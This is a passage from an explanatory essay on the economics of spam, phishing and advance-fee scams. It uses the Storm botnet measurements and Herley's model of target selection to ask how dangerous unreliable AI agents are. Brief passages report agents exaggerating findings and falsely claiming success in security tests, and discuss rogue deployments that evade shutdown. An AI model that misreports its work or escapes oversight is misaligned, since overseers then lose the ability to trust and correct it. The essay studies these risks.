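# The economics of spam and phishing as a guide to unreliable AI agents

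## What are mass attacks, and why compare AI agents with them?

Mass attacks are frauds and intrusions attempted on very large numbers of people or computers, in the hope of profiting from the few attempts that succeed. The most familiar is spam, or unsolicited bulk email. A phishing message imitates a bank, an employer or some other trusted sender to get the reader to hand over a password, open a harmful file or pay a false invoice. In advance-fee fraud, the criminal promises the victim a large sum but first asks for a smaller payment, supposedly to release it. In the best-known version, the sender claimed to be the "son of the late king of Nigeria". Schneier and Raghavan (2023) recall in *LLMs and Phishing* that this email was so common it became a joke on late-night television.

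Nearly all of these messages fail. When researchers measured spam sent through the Storm network of hijacked computers in 2008, fewer than one message in ten million led to a sale. Spammers carried on because one more message cost them almost nothing. Advance-fee fraud also has labour costs, because somebody has to answer the replies and coax each victim towards paying, which can take weeks.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps to reach a goal. It might run commands on a computer, search websites or keep up a conversation for days. Agents fail too, and they fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes half the time. In November 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max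 at about 2 hours 40 minutes on its software tasks. A year later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Ordinary work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at a stricter 80% success rate and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. An agent can therefore be called reliable or unreliable only at a particular task, since the same model can be dependable at a ten-minute job and close to hopeless at a month-long one.

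A misaligned agent is an AI agent that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Mild cases are common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs on difficult tasks will sometimes do very unintended things in order to succeed. A severe case would be what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The economics differ from those of crime because a criminal who uses an agent pays for each attempt and keeps the proceeds, while a misaligned agent may be spending its developer's money on a goal that has no price.

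### The dispute over unreliable agents

People who study AI risk disagree about how dangerous an agent is if it fails most of the time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it treated unreliability as a reason to worry less about rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate without humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR thought this very unlikely within the following six months. An agent hiding from police and fraud-prevention teams would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations", and agents that could solve hour-long coding problems were still making catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine. That six-month period has now ended. By early 2026 METR believed that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could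 not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness to increase substantially within months.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) raises, and then answers, a similar doubt about criminals: break-ins often require stealth and operational discipline, so criminals may prefer not to risk an operation on an expensive tool that works only some of the time.

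Those who disagree point to spam, which almost always fails but has persisted for decades. Unlike a human swindler, software can also be copied and run again. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* argues that phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up fake websites, were unreliable at first but still made money at scale. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues more generally that attackers can repeat a campaign until one works, and that a failure does them little harm unless it alerts the defenders. Schneier and Raghavan go further and treat unreliability as an asset. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, confidently make things up. That is a defect in most jobs, but it can help a scammer keep a conversation going whatever the target says.

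Much of this disagreement comes from having different tasks in mind. METR was considering an operation that has to keep going while it is being pursued, where one bad mistake can end it. In a phishing campaign, a message that fools nobody does not make the next one less likely to work. The persistence of spam is therefore good evidence that a tiny success rate can support that sort of business, but rather weak evidence about agents that must get a long sequence of things right.

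The comparison also connects two fields of research that developed separately. Security economics studies what attacks cost and what they earn. One of its best-known results is Cormac Herley's 2012 explanation that Nigerian email scammers benefit from telling an obviously dubious story because it saves them from wasting time on people who would never pay. Research on agent reliability studies how often and how consistently agents succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

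Some authors have connected mass attacks with AI. Schneier and Raghavan applied Herley's argument to language models in 2023, and a brief remark about phishing kits in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* explicitly uses past mass attacks to answer a worry about unreliable agents. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether language models will run an advance-fee scam in an online marketplace, cites Herley. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compares the price of running a romance scam with agents and with human labour. All of these concern people who misuse AI, so extending the comparison to agents with aims of their own takes a separate argument.

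### When repeated attempts pay

An attempt is one try at one target or task, such as sending a message, pursuing a conversation or running an agent. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's or agent's goal. The cost per attempt, C, is everything spent on one attempt, successful or not, including the cost of checking whether it worked. The value of a success, V, is what a success brings in, and the net gain, G, is V minus C.

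A success earns G and a failure loses C. The average result of an attempt is therefore

pG − (1 − p)C = p(V − C) − (1 − p)C = pV − C.

Attempts are profitable on average when the success rate, p, times the value of a success, V, exceeds the cost of an attempt, C. The success rate therefore has to exceed C/V, the break-even rate.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $500. The attacker breaks even when 1 in 500 attempts succeeds, a rate of 0.2%. An attacker who fails 99% of the time spends $100 per success (the cost per success, C/p) and makes a $400 profit on each. One who fails 99.9% of the time spends $1,000 to earn $500 and soon gives up. Someone who watched only a few dozen attempts by each would probably think both were hopeless.

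The success rate needed to break even rises in proportion to the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs a cent, one success in 50,000 is enough, but if it takes $50 of somebody's time, the attacker needs one in ten. A failure rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an activity can sustain itself.

Researchers on AI and security have reached the same condition in other ways. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a game theory study, states it from the defender's side, assuming that every unblocked attack succeeds. Attacking becomes unprofitable once the share of blocked attacks exceeds 1 − C/V. If C is $1 and V is $500, that threshold is 99.8%, so an attacker would still profit against a filter that blocks 99% of attempts.

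*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) adds that p depends on what both sides spend. An attacker can raise p by putting more effort into each target, but that also raises C. Suppose a $1 message succeeds 1% of the time and nets $4 on average. A tailored message costing $10 breaks even at a 2% success rate, and must succeed more than 2.8% of the time to net more per target than the $1 message. On this account, AI might change how much success an attacker gets for each dollar of effort.

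The rule describes an average, and results can take many attempts to approach it. At exactly the break-even rate in the example, 500 attempts have about a 37% chance of producing nothing, so an operator with only $500 could easily go broke. The larger difficulty is deciding what to include in C. An anonymous spammer loses only the cost of sending a failed message, but a failed break-in may lead to an arrest or show the defenders how the attacker works. If each $1 attempt also carried a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the expected cost would rise to $101 and the break-even rate from 0.2% to just over 20%. People who disagree about whether unreliable agents are fairly harmless are often, in effect, assuming different values of C.

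*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, tested models from mid-to-late 2025 on ten laboratory websites, each containing a flaw inspired by a real security problem. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges. Including failed runs, each success cost under $1 on six of the solved challenges and between $1 and $10 on the other three. The companies chose this measure because it suits attackers who have many possible targets, can retry without consequence and need to succeed only occasionally.

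The figures leave out the cost of building the agent, fitting it to a target and paying any human involved. The test design also kept them low, because each site held a hidden string of text that proved a break-in had worked, so checking cost almost nothing. The companies observed that without such a marker, agents tended to report false successes and exaggerate minor findings.

### Three kinds of repetition

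"Trying again" can mean trying many targets once each, trying one target many times, or running many copies at once. People discussing unreliable agents often switch between these meanings, although the same success rate has different consequences in each case.

Spam is a clear example of an attack that tries many targets once each. The spammer does not care who buys, and a refusal from one recipient has no effect on the next. Here p depends mostly on who the recipients are, since most of them would never buy anything however good the message was. Sending the message to the same people again would do little to raise p, so the supply of people worth reaching limits the spammer.

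An attacker who wants to break into one particular target can keep trying for as long as the target allows. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack* gives the example of a four-digit PIN. The attacker, or more likely a program, guesses 0000, then 0001, and so on until the lock opens. There are 10,000 combinations, so the attack is certain to succeed if nothing stops it. If the lock freezes after three wrong guesses, the chance of success falls to 0.03%.

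Agents can benefit from this kind of persistence. On three of the challenges set by Wiz Research and Irregular, agents found the flaw in only 30% to 60% of runs. But each run cost around $2, and the companies counted the challenges as solved because four or five runs would probably be enough. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. The blog essay *Failure got cheap* describes a larger case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system over roughly 1,000 runs, for a total of less than $20,000.

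Repeated runs at one target are seldom independent, however, and the dependence can lower or raise the chance of success. Every run failed the tenth challenge in the Wiz and Irregular test, which required searching the public history of the target's code. None of the agents searched it. A human tester who reached a dead end switched to a different approach, while the agents tried variations on the one that had failed. *Failure got cheap* calls this sort of obstacle a wall, because no number of attempts will succeed if the chance of clearing one necessary step is zero. The same essay points out that later runs can also use passwords or techniques that earlier ones found. The success rate then rises as the attempts go on, and a calculation that treats the runs as independent will understate the danger.

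Running many copies at once need not change p or C for any single attempt, but it increases the number of attempts that fit into a day. A fraud gang needs to find people to hold a thousand conversations, whereas Schneier and Raghavan foresaw a single scammer running hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel from a laptop. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), drawing on studies of GPT-4-era models, likewise judged it both possible and economical to scale AI-driven break-ins to high volumes. Higher volume makes defense harder even when the attacks are no better than before. The argument in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* implies that if the number of attempts per day doubles, defenders have to halve the share that gets through to keep the number of intrusions the same.

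The copies may each target different people, as spam does, or all attack the same computer. In the second case, a thousand copies of one model are probably much less effective than a thousand independent attackers, because they share the model's blind spots and a defender who learns to recognise one has a fair chance of recognising the rest.

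## How could spam pay when almost every message failed?

Until 2008, outsiders could roughly estimate only two of the three quantities in the break-even rule. They could estimate the cost per attempt from the prices that senders for hire charged, and the value of a success from the commissions that online shops offered. The success rate was much harder to find out because it depends on how hundreds of millions of people respond to unwanted messages, so people guessed. Joshua Corman of IBM, for example, said that spam from the Storm network alone was generating "millions and millions of dollars every day".

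In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) counted what others had guessed. They reasoned that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer" and found a way to see what a spammer sees without sending any spam themselves.

### Inside the Storm network

Storm was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Most of the infected machines were workers, which sent the spam. They received their orders from a handful of master servers through proxies, other infected machines that relayed messages in both directions. Storm automatically picked its proxies from infected computers that other machines could reach over the internet, so the researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines and waited for workers to connect. Over the experiment, 75,869 workers connected.

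When a worker requested a task, it received a message template, a list of email addresses, and lists of words and links to insert into the template. These instructions passed through the researchers' machines, which replaced Storm's links with links to harmless websites the researchers had built. The worker then sent the spam to the same people as before, but anyone who clicked a link reached one of the researchers' sites.

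One of the websites was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy that Storm usually advertised. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, and the researchers never collected names or card numbers. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale, although some of those visitors might have changed their minds or had their cards refused. The other imitated an electronic postcard service, a ruse Storm used to get people to install its software. The researchers' version of that software only reported that somebody had run it, and then closed.

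Many of the visitors to the pharmacy were crawlers, programs that security companies run to see where the links in spam lead. The researchers had to identify them by their behaviour. Crawlers made up about a tenth of the internet addresses that visited the pharmacy but generated 87% of the page requests. None of them completed a purchase, so mistakes in identifying crawlers could not have inflated the sales count.

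The experiment ran in March and April 2008 and covered three campaigns. One advertised the pharmacy. The other two, a postcard campaign and an April Fool's Day version of it, spread Storm's own software.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
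| Visits to the website, excluding crawlers | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

About three-quarters of the pharmacy messages were never accepted for delivery, because the address did not exist or the receiving server refused the sender. Spam filters then caught most of the rest. The researchers could not tell how many messages reached an inbox overall, but they had added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. Among these accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail.

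Those filtering figures suggest that the customers were unevenly spread. Across the whole campaign, one message in 33,000 led to a visit. If every mail provider had filtered as well as Gmail, nearly half the people who got the message in their inbox would have had to click on it, which is hard to believe. Much of the response probably came from people whose providers filtered badly, or who went looking in their junk folders. The success rate therefore varied a great deal between recipients, and Storm made little use of that variation.

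The two malware campaigns succeeded 47 and 70 times as often as the pharmacy campaign. Filtering explains little of the difference, since mail servers accepted about the same share of messages in all three. Most of it arose after people clicked the link. About one visitor in 12 to the postcard site ran the program, while only one in 376 at the pharmacy tried to buy anything, evidently because the greeting card was free and the pills cost $100.

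### What a million messages earned

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. That is $7.86 for every million messages.

The spammer would have kept only part of the revenue. Online pharmacies of this sort usually worked through affiliate programs, which supplied the website, took the payments and shipped the goods, while independent advertisers brought in customers for a commission. Kanich and colleagues assumed a roughly even split, which leaves the advertiser $3.93 per million messages. The going rate for spam delivery was a little under $80 per million.

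Each message cost $0.00008 to send and each sale was worth about $49, so under the break-even rule one message in 610,000 had to produce a sale. The actual rate was one in 12.4 million. Anyone who had hired a sender for the whole campaign would have paid about $27,800 and got back about $1,370, roughly a twentieth of that. To break even, they would have needed a delivery price of $3.93 per million messages.

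At the hired rate, spam would have cost $993 per customer, far more than the roughly $12 per response for the cheapest advertisements sent by post. Postal advertisements cost at least 25 cents each, some 3,000 times as much as a spam message, but about 2% of the people who received one responded.

The campaign made only 28 sales, so luck might have distorted the result. With the same underlying success rate, a campaign of this size could easily have produced anywhere from 19 to 40 sales. Even with 40, hired spam would have cost 14 times what it earned, so chance alone cannot explain the loss.

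Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against using their rates to justify assumptions in any other context, because other products and tactics would have other results. Their own malware campaigns, sent from the same network in the same few weeks, had success rates dozens of times higher than the pharmacy campaign. The pharmacy figure of one in 12 million is a careful measurement of one product, too narrow to use as the success rate of spam in general.

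### Sending from other people's computers

Storm nevertheless kept advertising the pharmacy, so presumably somebody was making money. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were sending the spam for their own profit and did not have to pay the market price for delivery.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaigns themselves. These went to almost the same mix of email providers as the postcard campaigns, which must have been the owners' own work because their purpose was to recruit new machines for Storm. Storm also copied email addresses from the hard drives of infected computers, and these addresses later appeared on the lists for both kinds of campaign. Smaller campaigns sent through Storm showed neither pattern, which suggests that outside customers had paid for those.

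The owners of the Storm botnet could send another million messages for almost nothing, because the people whose computers they had hijacked paid for the electricity and the internet connection. Their main expense was writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed cost about as much as "two or three good programmers". That cost stayed about the same however many messages Storm sent, so the owners needed to send a lot of them to cover it.

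The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network. Scaled up to the whole network, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. If it had been active every day, it would have made about $3.5 million a year, with $1.75 million left after the affiliate split. That was still a decent business, though far smaller than the millions of dollars a day reported in popular accounts.

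If the programmers cost $300,000 a year in total, the owners had to send about 76 billion messages to pay them, at $3.93 per million messages. Storm would have taken a little under three months to send that many. A botnet a tenth of the size, with the same success rate and the same programmers, would have lost money every year. A spammer who earns so little per message has to send a very large number of them, and hijacking other people's computers made that affordable.

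The hijacked machines were not quite free either, because botnets have to replace computers that their owners clean up or throw away. Recruiting each new machine took between 178,000 and 265,000 messages. Workers in the pharmacy campaign sent an average of about 11,000 messages each through the researchers' proxies, and a machine would have had to send 16 to 24 times that many postcards to recruit its own replacement. Storm seems to have had little trouble finding enough new machines, since Kanich and colleagues estimated that its recruiting campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 a day.

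This explanation leaves open why Storm's owners would use their machines to earn $4 per million messages when delivery sold for $80. The researchers answered that the market for hired spam was not yet large or efficient enough for competition to lower prices. If so, there were probably too few buyers at $80 to occupy a network that could send close to a billion pharmacy messages a day, and the owners may have been using capacity they could not sell.

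Evidence from years later supports part of the inference. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs Peter Levashov* describes a Russian spammer who pleaded guilty in September 2018. Levashov had controlled Storm and two other botnets, harvested personal information from infected computers and sent spam. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, Krebs on Security (2021), that Levashov also leased Storm to others. Neither account establishes who sent the campaign that the researchers measured.

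### The pharmacies' own books

Kanich, Weaver and colleagues later noticed, in *Show Me the Money*, that many spam-advertised shops numbered their orders in sequence. A researcher who bought something on Monday and again on Friday could subtract the first order number from the second to find how many orders the shop had received in between. They applied this method to seven pharmacy programs and three sellers of counterfeit software, and estimated that the largest took in more than $1 million a month.

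Soon afterwards, a feud between rival Russian programs gave researchers sales records instead of estimates. The two sides, or people sympathetic to them, broke into each other's systems and leaked what they found. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed the records of three programs, covering over $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010. The records could have been forged, but the team had placed test orders with all three programs for earlier research, and every order was in the right database with the correct details. SpamIt, the program that specialised in email spam, had taken $92 million from about 535,000 customers in just under three years.

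These records can be used to check the accounts for Storm. Commissions were usually 30% to 40% of the sale, less than the 50% assumed in 2008, so a hired campaign would have cost 25 to 34 times what it earned. Other details were more favourable to the spammer. SpamIt's average completed order was worth $135, and 38% of its revenue came from repeat customers, whom the 2008 experiment could not observe. Even if every Storm sale had been that large, and the advertiser had also earned a 40% commission on all the repeat business, the income would have been only about $7 per million messages, against $80 for delivery.

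Yet some advertisers who used other people's botnets made a lot of money. SpamIt's owners ran a sister program, GlavMed, which drew most of its customers through search engines. Across the two programs, the second most successful advertiser earned close to $3 million while using spam from several botnets. McCoy and colleagues cited this as an example of botnet operators renting out their networks. Such an advertiser must have paid much less than $80 per million messages, sold to far more than one recipient in 12 million, or both. Hired spam could therefore be profitable, even though Storm's pharmacy campaign would not have been at the quoted price.

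The same records are a reason to be cautious about the $3.5 million projection. Storm's operator received only $169,000 in commissions over almost three years for advertising SpamIt's sites directly. McCoy and colleagues pointed out that botnet operators could have worked for other programs too, and that many rented their networks to third parties, so the payments may not include everything a botnet earned. But the projection also assumed that Storm would send pharmacy spam continuously. The 28 attempted purchases are much firmer evidence than the annual total extrapolated from them.

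Most people who advertised these pharmacies earned very little from it. The top tenth of advertisers brought in between 75% and 90% of each program's revenue. Half of SpamIt's advertisers earned less than $3,320 a year, and half of GlavMed's earned less than $292. But the five most successful advertisers across the three programs each made more than $1 million in their best twelve months.

The programs were in a better position than their advertisers because they paid commission only when a sale went through. A million ignored messages cost them nothing, so they could let hundreds of advertisers experiment and fail. After commissions, pills, postage, card processing and overheads, a successful program kept 10% to 20% of its revenue. McCoy and colleagues thought SpamIt would probably clear more than $10 million in a year when its largest advertiser might make $2 million.

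The business depended on a continuing supply of buyers. SpamIt gained about 3,600 new customers a week, and the rate held steady for years. Stefan Savage, who worked on both the Storm experiment and the leaked records, told Krebs on Security (2012) that "sending spam to everyone on the planet gets you new customers" and that the market was nowhere near saturated. Customers also tended to get what they had ordered, which helps explain the repeat business. The researchers placed several hundred orders of their own over the years and almost always received a product.

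The leaked records stop in 2010, so they help explain how spam made money when it advertised pharmacies, but they are weak evidence of what it earns now.

### Small profits and large costs to others

Spam earned little compared with the harm it caused. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for each dollar of revenue. In a working-paper version of the article, they calculated that this ratio was three times as high as for car theft.

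The true ratio of costs to revenue may well be higher. The costs are for the United States alone, while the revenue is for the whole world, and Rao and Reiley chose a much lower cost than the $50 billion that other authors often cited. Revenue also overstates what the spammers gained, since they spent some of it on pills and postage.

Such a lopsided result is possible because the C in the spammer's calculation includes only what the spammer pays. It leaves out the time recipients spend deleting messages and the cost of the servers that store and sort them. If Storm's pharmacy campaign did harm at the average rate, it imposed about $273,000 in costs on others while attracting $2,731.88 in attempted orders.

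A low success rate makes this worse, because spammers have to send more messages for each sale. Each $98 order in the Storm experiment took 12.4 million messages, and mail servers had to accept and deal with about three million of them. Kanich and colleagues noted that better filters had pushed spammers into sending even more, which is the natural response to a falling success rate when messages are this cheap.

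Low profits can also be a sign of expensive defences. *Show Me the Money* concluded that the spam-advertised pharmacy market earned far less each year than the world spent on anti-spam technology. That spending was part of the reason the spammers earned so little, and Rao and Reiley thought the harm would have been much greater without it. The spammers' modest income therefore doesn't show that people could safely have stopped defending themselves.

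Thin margins left spammers vulnerable to even a small increase in the cost of sending. Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per message before anyone took a share, so it would have lost money if each message had cost a thousandth of a cent to send.

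## Why do attackers filter their targets when each attempt costs something?

Like Storm, an advance-fee scammer can afford to write to everyone. But each reply then takes up the scammer's time, and most of the people who reply will never pay. The scammer has to decide whom to spend time on without knowing who will pay.

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley analysed how attackers choose targets in his 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Security engineers already worried about false positives, such as an antivirus program flagging a harmless file, and Herley pointed out that attackers have them too. An attacker's false positive is a target that costs something to pursue and yields nothing. In advance-fee fraud, it might be a man who replies eagerly for three weeks, then talks to his bank and sends no money.

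### A model of choosing targets

Herley's model has a population of N people, some of whom are viable targets, meaning that attacking them would yield a gain. A target is viable only if the attacker ends up with the money. If a thief steals a bank password but cannot permanently move the money out of the account, the attack has failed. Wealth alone does not make someone viable either, since the world's billionaires are easy to identify but few people have managed to rob them.

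The density, d, is the share of viable targets in the population. The attacker makes a net gain of G from pursuing a viable target and loses C from pursuing anyone else. The attacker cannot see who is viable but can see clues, such as where people live or how they answer a message. Herley assumes that the attacker combines these clues into a score and pursues everyone whose score is above a threshold.

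Two numbers describe how well this works. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets that the attacker pursues. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people that the attacker pursues. There are d·N viable people and (1 − d)·N others, so the expected return is

(d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N.

An attacker who pursues everyone has tp = fp = 1. That makes money if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C, which rearranges to

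d > C/(G + C).

Since G + C equals V, the value of a success, this is the same break-even rule as before, with the density of viable targets in place of the success rate. If one person in 100 is viable, a success has to net more than 99 times what an attempt costs. Attacking a random subset of people doesn't help, because the average result per attempt is the same as for attacking everyone. When C is close to zero, as it was for Storm, almost any density is high enough.

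At lower densities the attacker has to be selective, and the profit depends on how good the clues are.

### How selective to be

In WNYC Studios' *Why Nigerian Email Scams Work*, the psychologist Daniel Simons compares a scammer's search for victims to a hearing test in which people report whether they heard a faint beep. For the scammer, he said, "the gullible people are the beeps". People who say yes at the slightest hint catch nearly every beep but also report some that never sounded, while people who wait until they are certain make few false reports but miss many beeps.

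A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of this trade-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the attacker pursues nobody. It moves up and to the right as the attacker relaxes the threshold, and ends at the top right corner, where they pursue everyone. The curve is a straight diagonal line if the clues are worthless. If the clues are any good, it climbs steeply at first, because viable people are concentrated among the highest scores, and then flattens out.

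The usual measure of a filter's quality is the chance that a randomly chosen viable person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one. Random guessing would give 50%. Herley's main example is a filter that ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time. The two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for the viable group.

To find the best threshold, suppose the attacker relaxes it very slightly. This raises tp by a small amount, Δtp, and fp by Δfp. The additional victims are worth d·Δtp·G·N and the additional wasted attempts cost (1 − d)·Δfp·C·N. Relaxing the threshold pays until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

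Δtp/Δfp = ((1 − d)/d)·(C/G).

Herley calls this the optimal operating point. At this point, a person whose score is exactly on the threshold has a C/V chance of being viable, so the formula applies the break-even rule to each person individually. Nearly everyone the attacker pursues has a higher chance than that, so a selective attacker's overall success rate is above the break-even rate.

In Herley's worked example, a successful attack nets nine times the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $1 and a success nets $9, an attacker with the 90% filter and 10,000 people to choose from would do as follows.

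| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Viable people pursued | 818 (81.8%) | 34 (34%) |
| Non-viable people pursued | 1,638 (18.2%) | 129 (1.3%) |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 33% | 21% |
| Result of pursuing everyone | $0 | −$9,000 |
| Result with the best threshold | about $5,700 | about $180 |

When one person in ten is a viable target, pursuing everyone exactly breaks even. Filtering gives up 182 victims but avoids 7,362 wasted attempts, which produces a good profit. When only one person in 100 is viable, the number of viable people falls to a tenth of its earlier level, but the number of victims falls to about a 24th because the attacker also has to tighten the filter. Profit falls even more, to about a 32nd.

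The attacker now skips 66 viable people because they look too much like people who wouldn't pay. They are no better protected than before, and would still pay if anyone approached them.

The 81.8% in the first column is also an upper limit whenever pursuing everyone would lose money. In that case, the slope at the best threshold has to be greater than one, which on this curve means pursuing less than 81.8% of viable people. Herley considered even this limit generous, because real attackers have competitors and have to guess the density of viable people.

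### When viable targets are very rare

According to the abstract of Herley's paper, a tenfold reduction in the density of viable people can cut the number of victims by a factor of 1,000. That figure comes from a rather extreme case, with the 90% filter, a net gain 100 times the cost of an attempt, and a density that falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The share of viable people worth pursuing then drops from about 0.19% to about 0.0015%.

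In a population of 200 million, this reduces the number of victims from about four to almost none, though the attack was barely viable as a business even with four.

The result also depends heavily on the filter. With one that gets the order right 99% of the time, and everything else the same, victims fall about 26-fold. At the higher of the two densities, 200 million people include 2,000 viable ones, and the best strategy would catch about four of them with the 90% filter, 70 with a 95% filter and 640 with a 99% filter. (The paper gives 80 for the 90% filter, but its own slope figures show that this is roughly the result for the 95% one.)

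A tenfold fall in density raises the required slope at least tenfold whatever the shape of the curve, so the attacker has to be more selective about a smaller group. How much more selective depends on the extreme ends of the two bell curves, where the highest-scoring people are. Herley chose bell curves because they are standard in this kind of work, and he had no data on real victims to fit them to. The 1,000 is therefore best read as an illustration of how badly an attacker can do with a mediocre filter and very few viable targets.

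### Running out of money

If a success nets 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, it can be worth pursuing somebody with only a one in 1,000 chance of paying. But at those odds an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts, on average, for each success, and Herley argued that most attackers could not wait that long.

At a success rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 36.8% chance of finding nobody. If each attempt costs $20, they will have spent $20,000, and their next success will only recover that money. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has a 60.6% chance of going broke before finding anyone (0.999 to the power of 500; the paper gives 60.1%).

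These figures make the attacker's position look somewhat worse than it is in the model, because one in 1,000 is the chance that the least promising person worth pursuing is viable, and the others are better prospects. With the 90% filter and one viable person in 10,000, the average chance among those pursued is about one in 410. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would find no viable person about 9% of the time, and 500 attempts about 30% of the time, which is still a serious risk for an attacker with no reserves.

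An attacker with little money therefore has to be pickier than the formula for maximum profit suggests. Herley considers one who needs a victim every 20 attempts or so. If one person in 10,000 is viable, the required slope rises from about 10 to about 500, and with the 90% filter the share of viable people worth pursuing drops from roughly 36% to 0.6%. This attacker gives up most of the possible profit to avoid a long run of failed attempts.

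It is also hard for an attacker to tell bad luck from a bad plan. After 500 failures, the next victim may be only a few attempts away or the whole idea may be hopeless, and the only way to find out is to continue. Herley gives the example of an attacker who thinks the filter is 99% accurate when it is 90%, expects five times the true gain, and believes viable people are ten times as common as they are. The victims turn out to be worth about 1/6,900 of what the attacker expected, and that assumes the attacker somehow sets the right threshold for the true conditions. Using the looser threshold based on the mistaken beliefs would lose money.

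### Learning to recognise rare victims

To build a better filter, an attacker needs examples of both viable and non-viable people. Non-viable people are easy to find, but viable ones are scarce when the attacker needs the filter most. Herley thought it might take hundreds of known victims to build a filter that was 99% accurate. If one person in 100,000 is viable, finding 200 of them by chance would take about 20 million attempts, or $400 million at $20 each. Starting with the 90% filter is cheaper, but it would find only about four viable people in a population of 200 million.

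Where victims are common, the attacker collects examples quickly and can improve the filter, although a mediocre filter would have been good enough. Doctors and engineers can also pool their data with others working on the same problem, but attackers have little reason to do so because anyone they help becomes a competitor for the same victims.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses medical tests to show how hard it is to identify viable targets. In the figures it cites, mammograms detected about 94% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 6.5% of healthy women, so a woman with cancer was about 14 times as likely to be flagged. If one person in 10,000 is viable and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the clues used to choose targets have to be about 500 times as common among viable people as among everyone else. Mammography had decades of research and a very large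 number of confirmed cases behind its ratio of 14.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a doctor wants to find nearly all the cancers, while an attacker can settle for a few obvious victims. A filter can reach a ratio of 500 by ignoring almost everyone, but that leaves the attacker with few people to rob, which is another form of the same difficulty.

### Why the email is absurd

Herley then asked why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. On a website that collected scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. By 2011, "Nigerian Scam" was one of the five searches Google suggested when someone typed "Nigeria". The scammers were already lying about their names, a dead general and a secret deposit box, so they could easily have claimed to be writing from Switzerland.

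Herley argues that the email works as the filter, because scammers can't see who is gullible until people reply. A scammer loses nothing when people delete the email, and only the conversations with those who reply take much effort. A ridiculous story puts off anyone who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a sensible relative, and those are the people most likely to back out later.

The *Wall Street Journal* once gave the example of a scammer who sends 10,000 emails and gets 100 replies and one payment. Suppose each reply leads to a conversation that costs the scammer $20, and each victim pays $5,000. The scammer spends $2,000 and makes a $3,000 profit. Now suppose a more believable letter brings in 1,000 replies and two payments. The scammer has twice as many victims but spends $20,000 on conversations and loses $10,000.

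Economists call it a separating equilibrium when people with different hidden traits sort themselves by how they respond to the same offer. Marginal Revolution's *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012) applied the term to Herley's explanation. The same reasoning suggests defending against scammers by sending them plausible replies from people who will never pay. But scammers would probably screen for such decoys, as they do in the model in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026).

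### Is the explanation true?

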